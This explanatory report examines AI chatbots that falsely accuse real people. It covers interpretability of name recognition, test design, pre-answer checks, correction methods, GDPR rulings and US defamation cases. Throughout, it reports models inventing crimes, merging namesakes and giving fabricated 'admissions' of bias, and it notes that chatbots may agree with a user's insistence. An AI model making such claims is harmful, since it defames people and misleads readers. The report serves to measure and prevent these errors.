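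The researchers then strengthened the "unknown" signal, which made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the signal made refusals much rarer. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model normally declined to answer, but it invented facts about him when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The "unknown" signal seems to work partly by weakening the model's attention to the name, which later parts of the network need to retrieve facts.

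Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" signals appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name activates "known answer" signals, which suppress the "can't answer" signals. The model replied "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and apologised when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" signals, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

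The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" signals were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it had declined without any intervention. Recognising a name may therefore be more dangerous than not recognising it at all. Local journalists and others with a modest public presence may be at particular risk, as may private people who share a celebrity's name, although neither study tested accusations.

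This evidence comes from small or older models, and the tools explain only part of how they work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to alter the signals far beyond their normal strength, and strengthening "unknown name" was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that predicts wrong answers before the model gives them. Given one right and one wrong answer, their best signal ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time, which is well above chance but far too weak to be the only safeguard against a false accusation.

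### What can go wrong when a system searches

Search supplies facts that the training text mentioned once or not at all, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They add that the incentive to guess remains whenever search fails to find a confident answer. Searches for private people often fail because the only results may be about someone else with the same name.

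A system that attaches such a page to the wrong person can make a false accusation from an accurate article, as happened to Ashley MacIsaac. *MemFail* (2026), a test for systems that store text and retrieve it later, has a useful design for measuring this error. Each item has an essay of 10 to 15 sentences about one named person, followed by three questions. Some questions are about someone who does not appear in the essay. The system should reply that it has no information about that person, and if it applies facts from the essay to them, it has made a wrong-person error. An investigator could replace the essays with crime reports.

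A system can also find the right page and misread it, for instance by confusing a court reporter with a defendant. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a test that helps separate misreading from ignorance. A model chooses which of two scientists is the answer to a question, first from their names alone and then with both profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, it answers yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, such as whether Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the model answers the yes-or-no question correctly but picks the wrong scientist, it had the fact and failed to use it. If it picks the wrong scientist even with the profiles in the prompt, better search results are unlikely to help.

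Finally, a system may cite a page that does not contain the claim, as with the four sources beneath Google's statement about Wolf River Electric. An investigator should check separately whether each claim is true and whether its source supports it. Suppose sources support 90 of 100 linked claims, and of the other ten, six are true and four are false. Counting only false claims would miss the six true ones that a reader cannot verify from the link. Counting only unsupported claims would group those six with the four false ones, and would miss any false claims among the 90 that came from inaccurate pages.

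### How to measure false accusations

A model's error rate depends on whom users ask about, so a test should sample people at different levels of prominence and report the error rate for each group separately. Wikipedia page views are a convenient measure of prominence for public figures. The sample should also include private people, people whose work puts their names beside reports of crime, and people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime.

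Tests of what models say about private people need those people to take part, because often nobody else can say which statements are true. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography because he could recognise errors that an outsider would miss. One biography cannot represent people in general, but a few hundred volunteers could each test models on their own biographies.

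*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) offers a way to test whether models confuse people with nearly identical names, without harming anyone. The study trained models on invented people, then changed the middle names of 2,000 of them to create people the models had not seen, and asked the models where these new people were born. A test for false accusations could give some of the invented people criminal records and count how often a model attributes those records to people with nearly the same name.

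The questions should be neutral. *SpanUQ* rotated three short prompts, two of which asked for the subject's biography, while the third was "Tell me about X". For a private person, the question may also need to include a town or an occupation to identify them. Checkers then split each answer into separate claims and mark each one as true, false or impossible to verify. They should also flag every claim that alleges a crime, professional misconduct or something similarly damaging, and record how often the model declined to answer.

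Serious errors such as false accusations need a separate count, because an overall error rate hides them among trivial ones. For example, 1,000 answers might contain 20,000 claims, of which 1,000 are false. Four of these are false accusations, each in a different answer, and the rest are wrong dates and job titles. In that case, 5% of claims are false and 0.4% of answers accuse someone falsely. An update that corrected half of the wrong dates and job titles would almost halve the share of false claims but leave the rate of false accusations unchanged.

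AI models can do some of the checking. In Monperrus's test, leading models identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means they found every error and raised no false alarms. That is good enough to sort large numbers of answers but not to count rare events. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report 30 accusations in 3,000 answers that contain none. A human should read every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest.

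### What current benchmarks show

Published benchmarks give a rough idea of how often models are wrong about obscure facts. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its answers differ. The shares of wrong answers below follow from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

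| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5, but every model also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the researchers announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

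OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a similar problem on another knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered a record 57% of questions correctly but gave wrong answers to almost nine in ten of the rest. The site calls this "structurally inevitable", which is an overstatement because the model could have declined to answer.

These figures show that, as recently as this spring, leading models often answered when they should have declined, which is the behaviour that puts private people at risk. The figures do not measure the rate of false accusations, because both benchmarks cover many kinds of facts and count a wrong year as much as a wrong crime. SimpleQA's questions are also deliberately hard.

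### What a clean test can prove

False accusations may be too rare to show up in a test. Suppose a company asks its model 3,000 neutral questions about different people and sees no false accusations. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false accusations per million questions.

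If a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of questions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need to ask about three million questions without a failure. If one false accusation turns up in 3,000 questions, the upper limit rises from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The calculation requires independent trials from the population that matters. A company that asks about 100 people 30 times each also has 3,000 answers, but it has sampled only 100 people. If the model falsely accuses none of them, it could still tend to accuse up to about 3% of people in the wider population. A clean result for 3,000 celebrities is almost no evidence about private people. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to ask about many different people than to repeat the same names, and to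 ask mostly about the groups most likely to be accused.

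## Preventing and correcting false statements about people

Even a test with thousands of questions can miss a rare false accusation, so a developer also needs to check each answer before the user sees it. Some false statements will still get through, and the people they concern then need a correction that still works when someone rephrases the question.

### Four checks before an answer

The system first has to identify which person the user means, and a name is seldom enough. If one man in 10,000 has a particular name, a city with 400,000 men has about 40 men with that name. If one man in 200 is a plumber, the expected number of plumbers among them is only 0.2. A system could therefore require two matching details besides the name before it connects a news story to someone, and reject the match if any detail conflicts. When it has too few details, it can ask the user for more or describe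 the namesakes separately. Users may then have to answer an extra question, and the system will miss some true stories about the right man, because newspapers often leave out a person's occupation.

The system then searches for sources. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the Austrian privacy group, ChatGPT stopped calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web for the people users asked about. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and there was no convicted person with the same name whom the system could have confused with Holmen. The system should also search for the outcome of any legal case, because an arrest often gets more coverage than an acquittal.

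The third check compares each damaging claim in the draft answer with the passage meant to support it. A second model can check whether the passage is about the same person, in the same role and with the same outcome. The number of true claims lost for each false one removed depends heavily on how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose 200 of 10,000 damaging claims are false, and the check catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It removes 180 false claims and 490 true ones. A developer may accept that to protect people like Holmen, but some of the true claims removed would have warned a user about a dishonest financial adviser.

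Finally, the system should leave out any damaging claim that has no support, and decline to answer if nothing useful remains. But the two-attempt check that Kalai and colleagues tried removed some correct answers along with many wrong ones. The second attempt also roughly doubles the computation, and the wait too unless both attempts run at once. Agreement between the attempts is poor protection against merging two people's identities, because a model that reads the same misleading article twice may well make the same mistake twice.

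OpenAI has also trained its models to refuse requests for private information. Four Canadian privacy regulators examined this in a joint investigation of ChatGPT, summarised in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). According to the Office's full report, OpenAI told the regulators that GPT-3.5 blocked private information, such as home addresses, 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time, but it supplied no corroboration. OpenAI had no measure of whether the models would pass on rumours about people, so the figures are little evidence about false accusations.

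A developer can limit the delay by running the slower checks only when a draft contains both a person's name and a damaging claim, so most users would never wait for them.

### One common name, four errors

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about John Smith, a plumber in Leeds. The search finds four pages:

- the website of Smith's firm
- a news story about a John Smith from Bradford who went to prison for fraud
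- a court report on a builder who cheated elderly customers, in which the Leeds plumber was a witness
- a notice that officials charged the Leeds plumber with overcharging and later dropped the case

The model's draft answer makes four damaging claims about the plumber.

| Claim in the draft | Facts in the sources | Type of error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to prison for fraud | The Bradford man did | Merged identity | Identity, because the towns conflict |
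| He cheated elderly customers | The builder did | Wrong role | Support, because the plumber was a witness |
| A court convicted him of overcharging | Officials dropped the case | Overstated record | Support, because the outcome differs |
| He lost his gas registration | None of the pages mentions it | Invention | Declining, because the claim has no source |

The checks depend on one another. If the identity check accepts the Bradford story, a simple support check will accept it too, because the story is about a John Smith who went to prison for fraud. The support check therefore needs the plumber's town and occupation as well as his name. The search catches none of the errors by itself, and it retrieved the Bradford story in the first place. If it had also missed the notice about the dropped case and found only an older report of the charge, the system could have told the homeowner about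 the charge without its outcome, and every check would have passed.

After the checks, the answer can describe Smith's firm. Whether it should also mention the dropped charge depends on the developer's policy. A developer could include the charge with its outcome, or leave out minor charges that did not lead to a conviction. Either rule is defensible, but the developer should write it down, because otherwise two plumbers with the same history could be treated differently.

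### What to do after a complaint

The company should first try to reproduce the error by entering the complainant's exact prompt in many new sessions. If the error does not recur, a dated recording from the complainant should still be enough to keep the complaint open.

A complainant who types an accusation into ChatGPT fifty times may be adding to the problem, because, as noyb points out, OpenAI by default uses ChatGPT conversations for training. It does not use temporary chats for training, but these don't stay in the user's history, so the complainant has to record the screen to keep a copy.

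Next, the company should block the false claim while it looks for the cause. The repair depends on the type of error. If the system merged two people, the company should separate their records. If it gave someone the wrong role in an event, the company should improve the check that sources support each claim. If it invented a story, the usual repair is a rule that makes the model search or decline to answer when users ask about that person.

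The retest should use different wordings from the complaint. For the plumber, testers could ask about his career, reputation and legal history, misspell his name, and switch languages. They should also reverse the question and ask which plumbers in Leeds have been convicted of fraud. Running 20 wordings 15 times each gives 300 answers. If none contains the accusation, the average rate across those wordings is probably below 1%. Testers should then use a second set of questions to check that the system still gives true facts about the plumber and answers questions about other John Smiths.

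The company should repeat the test after every new model release or change to the search system. News coverage of a complaint can bring the error back, because it puts the person's name beside the accusation on many new pages. A search for Holmen now returns articles about murders that never happened, and a system that misinterprets them could repeat the story as fact.

### Why deleting an answer does not correct the model

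Deleting a saved conversation removes the record of one answer but does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that the model uses to calculate each new answer. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models do not store copies of the text they learned from. The weights contain no entry for John Smith that an engineer could open and correct. The same weights also contribute to answers to many other prompts, so an association that produced one false sentence can later produce another with different wording.

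When a model invents a story about someone, it may not contain a stored falsehood to delete. The model may have learned only that a name like Holmen's, in a question like his, often comes before a crime report. Removing every page about him from the training data would not remove that association, and would take away true facts that might have led to a better answer.

### Filters on names

A company can act faster by filtering a model's output than by changing the model. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it soon lifted the block.

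Users found that several other names had the same effect. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented against him. Guido Scorza was a board member of Italy's data protection authority, which was investigating OpenAI.

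This kind of filter matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone with the same name. Another Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write a CV with his name on it. The filter also hid true information, including the mayor's part in exposing the scandal. Yet it could miss a false accusation that identified him only by his office or misspelled his name.

Blocking was already too blunt a method in noyb's first complaint, in which a public figure had asked OpenAI to correct or erase his wrong date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him.

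OpenAI's methods have since become more precise. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. When someone asks for a correction, it can also prompt the model to search the web for current information about that person before answering. If it cannot correct an error, it puts the person's verified information on a blocklist, which keeps that information out of ChatGPT's answers.

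The blocklist works only if OpenAI can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who complained. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that this may often be impossible, for instance when the person has a common name. People with common names, who are among the most likely to be confused with a criminal, are therefore also among the least likely to get a block. An email address or phone number can help prove the connection, but a news story about a crime rarely contains either.

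### Retraining, editing and unlearning

The surest way to remove something a model learned is to train a new model without it. Training a leading model is too expensive to repeat for a single complaint, but companies can filter the data for the next one. OpenAI says that when it accepts a person's deletion request, it leaves their information out of future training runs. It has also built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on either.

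Masking should leave a model with fewer private facts to repeat, but the model must then rely more on search when someone asks about a private person. That may reduce invented claims but give the model more chances to combine details about different people, so the identity check becomes more important.

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model a little further on corrected examples. OpenAI told Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that it corrects errors this way where it can and otherwise excludes the person's information from the output, according to the regulator's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

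*Knowledge editing* is more targeted. Researchers find the layers of the network that contribute most to a particular statement, then calculate a small change to the weights that makes the model complete the statement differently. An edit that works for "John Smith was convicted of" may fail when a user names the crime and asks who was convicted of it. The edit can also change what the model writes about other John Smiths, and many edits can damage the model's general performance.

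*Unlearning* methods train a model to make an unwanted statement less likely while preserving its other abilities. They often suppress the information without removing it, and further training on other material can bring it back. Someone must also specify what the model should forget, which is feasible for a leaked address but much harder for claims the model invents, because a model that no longer calls a man a murderer may call him an embezzler instead.

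OpenAI told Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. This is correct if "untraining" means proving that a large model retains no trace of a person. Approximate methods could still reduce how often an error appears.

| Method | What it changes | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a name | Output | Emergency block for a rare name | Silences namesakes and hides true facts |
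| Filter on one detail | Output | A specific false claim about an identifiable person | Can miss new wordings |
| Forced web search | What the model reads | Inventions and outdated facts | Can bring in a namesake's record |
| Fine-tuning or editing | Some of the weights | A stable error that many users see | May fix one wording and disturb other facts |
| Unlearning | Some of the weights | Private text the model memorised | The information may return |
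| Retraining on filtered data | All the weights | Removing many people's data at once | Cost, and little effect on inventions |

When one person complains, a filter on one detail combined with a forced search is usually the best choice today, because the company can apply it quickly and reverse it if it causes harm. Changing the model's weights makes more sense for errors that affect many people, such as a tendency to invent criminal records.

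### What European data protection law gives the person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people rights against a company even if they cannot prove any financial loss. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have their data corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to have it erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. Article 15 lets them ask for a copy of their data and for information about where it came from. A company normally has one month to respond to such a request.

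noyb argues that these rules apply to what a model contains as well as to what it shows users. On this view, a filter merely hides false data that the company continues to process, and a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not replace accuracy. In Holmen's case, noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, and to impose a fine. Its lawyer in the earlier case went further and argued that a system which cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals at all.

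OpenAI replied to the Italian regulator that no large language model can be 100% accurate, and that it had told users since launch that ChatGPT was not an accurate source of information. It told Euronews (2025) that Holmen's complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search.

The improvement matters for Holmen's future, but it does not determine whether the original answer broke the law. noyb's argument about hidden data is strongest when a model has memorised a false statement. If the model instead generates the story while answering, the argument is weaker because the company may hold no false data between answers. noyb says only that the incorrect data "may still remain" in the system.

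A more basic objection is that an invented statement may not always be personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, proposes that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Under this test, a poem that casts a neighbour as a pirate would fall outside the GDPR. The answer about Holmen would probably fall within it, because it read like a biography and included his home town and a prison sentence.

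In May 2024, European regulators' joint task force on ChatGPT said that warnings help to prevent misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The task force acknowledged that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information, but found that users were likely to take the answers as accurate. These views were preliminary and, unlike a decision, do not bind OpenAI.

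### What regulators have decided

Italy's regulator came closest to a GDPR decision on accuracy. In April 2023 it ordered OpenAI to give people a way to correct false data about themselves, or to have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI answered that it was still researching correction and that people could email it or fill in a form. In November 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million for other violations, including a lack of transparency and age checks. It described the accuracy question as far from resolved. It passed that part of the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission because it regarded the alleged violation as continuing and OpenAI had had an establishment in Ireland since February 2024.

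The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision in March 2026. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary, explains that the judges ruled only on competence, finding that Ireland was the lead authority once OpenAI had an establishment there. The commentary criticises the ruling because Ireland may have no power over violations that ended before then. The ruling had little effect on the question of accuracy, because the Italian regulator had already sent it to Ireland.

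No other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same commentary credits regulators with getting results without lasting fines. Within weeks of Italy temporarily restricting ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. Holmen has had no such result. The Irish regulator has led his case since June 2025, according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026.

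In May 2026, Canada's federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had failed to meet accuracy requirements under Canadian law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. British Columbia's finding covered only certain uses because its law is narrower. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy but joined the others in finding that OpenAI gave people inadequate means to correct and delete their data.

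The regulators based their accuracy finding partly on OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-4, which covered nine categories, such as history, mathematics and code, but did not assess the general accuracy of statements about people. OpenAI disagreed with most of the regulators' findings but described new safeguards and promised further ones. The federal office declared the complaint well founded and conditionally resolved.

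The regulators considered the new safeguards but did not assess later models. OpenAI told them that it now tests GPT-5 with factual questions about people and requests for short biographies of notable figures. Those biographies are easy to check against public sources, but they would not cover someone like Holmen.

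## When a company is liable for what its model says about someone

A regulator can order a company to correct a false statement, but in the United States a person who wants compensation usually sues for defamation. They have to prove that the output contained a false statement of fact about them, that somebody else received it, that the company was at fault and, in most cases, that the statement caused damage.

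Three American lawsuits have tested these elements. Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, lost to OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 outputs, including accusations of rape and a conviction for assault. Judge Adams listed the outputs in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), and on 24 July 2026 she refused to dismiss the case. James Keene, the former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois because AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of that suit proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

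Walters's case went furthest. Judge Tracie Cason decided it by *summary judgment*, which means that both sides had exchanged evidence and she found no factual dispute that needed a trial. Starbuck and Keene have only survived motions to dismiss. Walters survived one too, in January 2024, when the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let his suit continue without giving reasons. He lost 16 months later.

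Starbuck also sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot wrote that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI, so no judge ruled on the claim.

### Whether the output states a fact

A false statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Walters lost on this point because of who the reader was. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then entered a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried again it produced a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money.

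Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's account of the ruling. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Besides the message about the link, Riehl had received one stating that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI also told the court about a line below the text box warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

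The message about the link was a stronger warning than a general notice because it concerned the document Riehl had asked about and gave him a reason to distrust that summary. A general notice appears beside true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

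Google asked for something close to that rule in January 2026, when it argued in Keene's case that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, as reported in Mealey's *Google* (2026). It pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described the overviews as starting points for research. Judge Durkin left the issue open because the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

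Adams also declined to decide the question in Delaware. Google asked her to take notice of its disclaimers, but she had no evidence of their wording, their prominence or whether people who looked up Starbuck had seen them. Even with that evidence, Google would have to explain why real readers act on its summaries, as a First Nation did when it cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert because of one.

### Whether anyone else received it

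In defamation law, *publication* means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. In Walters's case that person was Riehl, but in Georgia it counted against Walters that Riehl did not believe the output. OpenAI's *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024) had argued this point separately from what a reasonable reader would think. Adams held that Delaware law does not require the recipient to believe the statement, so a plaintiff whose reader was sceptical, as Riehl was, may do better in Delaware than in Georgia.

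Starbuck says that a woman approached him in 2025 to ask whether assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI product were true, and that another person believed, because of a Google product, that he had joined the Capitol riot. He also alleges that the outputs reached his children and colleagues. Google objected that he had not named the two strangers or described how they saw the statements. Adams ruled that a general description was enough for now, because a claimant could not be expected to investigate millions of readers before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties gather evidence. Starbuck's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the two would eventually have to give their names and testify.

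Seventeen of the 22 outputs date from 14 to 27 August 2025, just after Starbuck had written to Google's lawyers. That timing would fit a claimant running searches to collect evidence, which may be a problem for him because an output that only he saw does not count as published. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might turn out to be the only recipient but had to assume otherwise at this stage. Keene is better prepared on this point because his amended complaint names people who, he says, saw the same or similar results.

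### Fault, and why notice matters

A private person generally has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require ill will. The evidence of actual malice must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases.

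Cason held that Walters met neither standard. His radio programme reached 1.2 million people every quarter of an hour, and she treated him as a public figure at least on gun rights. On negligence, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable AI developer would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a careful person would not release a system that makes up false statements about others. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

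Her answer rules out the broad argument, but another claimant could make a narrower one. An expert might testify that a company failed to take an affordable precaution, such as checking a damaging sentence against its source before showing it to the user. Such testimony would also address a concern raised on Eric Goldman's blog that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

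Actual malice is difficult to apply to a language model because normally nobody at the company knows what the model will write before the user reads it. The model's own state of mind, if it has one, does not count, because the knowledge has to be Google's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Adams was stricter and said Starbuck must eventually show actual malice in the people at Google responsible for the publication. It is also not enough that a company knows its model makes mistakes. Cason asked for evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output Riehl received would probably be false.

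A victim's complaint can give the company that knowledge. The chatbot may then repeat the accusation in a new answer, when someone at the company may already know it is false. This differs from a newspaper that learns of an error after the copies have been sold and cannot recall them. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so he had no complaint to offer as evidence that the company knew.

Notice alone does not prove actual malice, since people also deny true accusations. A company that investigates a complaint and honestly concludes that its sources are right has not been reckless. A useful notice therefore quotes the output, includes proof that it is false, and reaches someone who can act on it.

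Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Google of spreading lies about him for nearly two years. These are the events he relies on:

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck complains on X about Google's chatbot Bard and tags Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacts him the same day. |
| 22 February 2024 | He complains on X again, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions starts following him. |
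| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help without success and has resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He writes to Google, and the letters reach its legal department. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI produces the 22 outputs in the lawsuit. |

All 22 outputs came after both letters. Google objected that Starbuck had not said what the letters contained, and that they went to lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams noted that Google had not produced the letters either. She reasoned that the letters might have listed the same accusations and reached people who could have stopped them, and that Delaware law required only that this be possible.

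The letters' contents will matter much more if the case reaches trial. A letter about the Capitol riot would be good evidence of what Google knew when four later outputs placed Starbuck there, but poor evidence about the output of 17 October, which accused him of shooting a man in the leg. The posts from 2023 and 2024 are weaker evidence still, because they concerned Bard, an older product, and different statements. Adams still took them into account, partly because Google had since merged Bard into Gemini, its current AI product.

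Keene, whom the court also treats as a public figure, can point to at least one later output that closely matches a complaint he made to Google. He says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. His amended court complaint of 14 October 2026 says that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google, an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. If he can prove that Google apologised for the same accusation, Google can hardly deny that it knew the accusation was false. The apology would also help Google to argue that nobody intended the error.

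The life sentence probably belongs to another prisoner, from whom Keene tried to get a confession for the FBI, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. If so, this is the same type of error Copilot made about Martin Bernklau.

Keene's newer allegations are more open to dispute. He objects to overviews from July and September 2026 that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. But he has written about his own drug conviction, and under US law a statement can contain inaccuracies without being defamatory if it is true in substance. Google can also argue that a complaint about a murder sentence didn't alert it to these descriptions.

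### The chatbot as a witness against Google

Starbuck also relies on statements by Google's AI about itself. He alleges that it "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users and "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically. If the second alleged admission were true, Google would have lied on purpose. Calvert (2026) discusses it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* as a new theory for proving actual malice.

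Google replied that Starbuck accuses its AI of constantly making things up, then asks the court to believe what it says. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the answers. Adams declined to throw out either allegation. Delaware judges ask whether a claim could possibly succeed, a standard that is easier to meet than the plausibility federal courts require. Adams found it possible that the AI keeps track of its users and counted them correctly, and that it can examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" and left the question of its reliability until after the exchange of evidence.

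Neither "admission" is good evidence of what it describes. A language model can write an exact figure as easily as a vague one, so the seven digits do not show that anyone counted. Chatbots do not normally have access to other users' conversations, and their training does not tell them their makers' motives. A chatbot may also agree that it has a bias just because a user keeps asking.

If the system also generated claims that it had defamed several invented people to millions of users, its figure for Starbuck would be worthless as evidence. Google's records are a better source. Its server logs could show how many people received the statements, and its internal messages and design documents could show whether anyone wanted to harm him.

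### Damage, and whether anyone has won any

Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for harm. Courts can often presume damage from a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires. The lack of recoverable damages was her third ground for ruling against him, after the lack of a factual statement and the lack of fault, and each ground alone was enough for OpenAI to win. Because the claim failed on all three, the ruling gives little guidance about a case in which a reader believed the accusation, the company ignored a complaint and the accused person lost income.

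Starbuck's alleged harm is mostly emotional. He says that people have threatened to kill him and that he fears someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family. Google argued that Tennessee law, which might apply because he lives there, does not presume damage from defamation. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury, so Starbuck's claim could continue under either state's law.

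The sum Keene wants is unclear. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his amended complaint, but for "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph, which seems to mean $250 million. Wolf River Electric has better evidence of financial loss, namely cancelled contracts.

No court has awarded damages in any of these lawsuits. Keene's case, Wolf River's case and Starbuck's case against Google have not reached trial. Jeffery Battle's dispute with Microsoft went to arbitration, and MacIsaac dropped his suit. Starbuck and Meta settled, but neither disclosed whether Meta paid him. Lawyers deciding whether to take such a case therefore have no award to help them estimate what it might be worth.

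### The Munich injunction

The two Munich publishers wanted a court order to stop Google, which is easier to obtain in Germany than compensation. A German court can prohibit an unlawful statement without finding that the defendant was careless or knew it was false. The Munich regional court could therefore rule against Google on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26) without deciding the questions of fault on which Walters lost.

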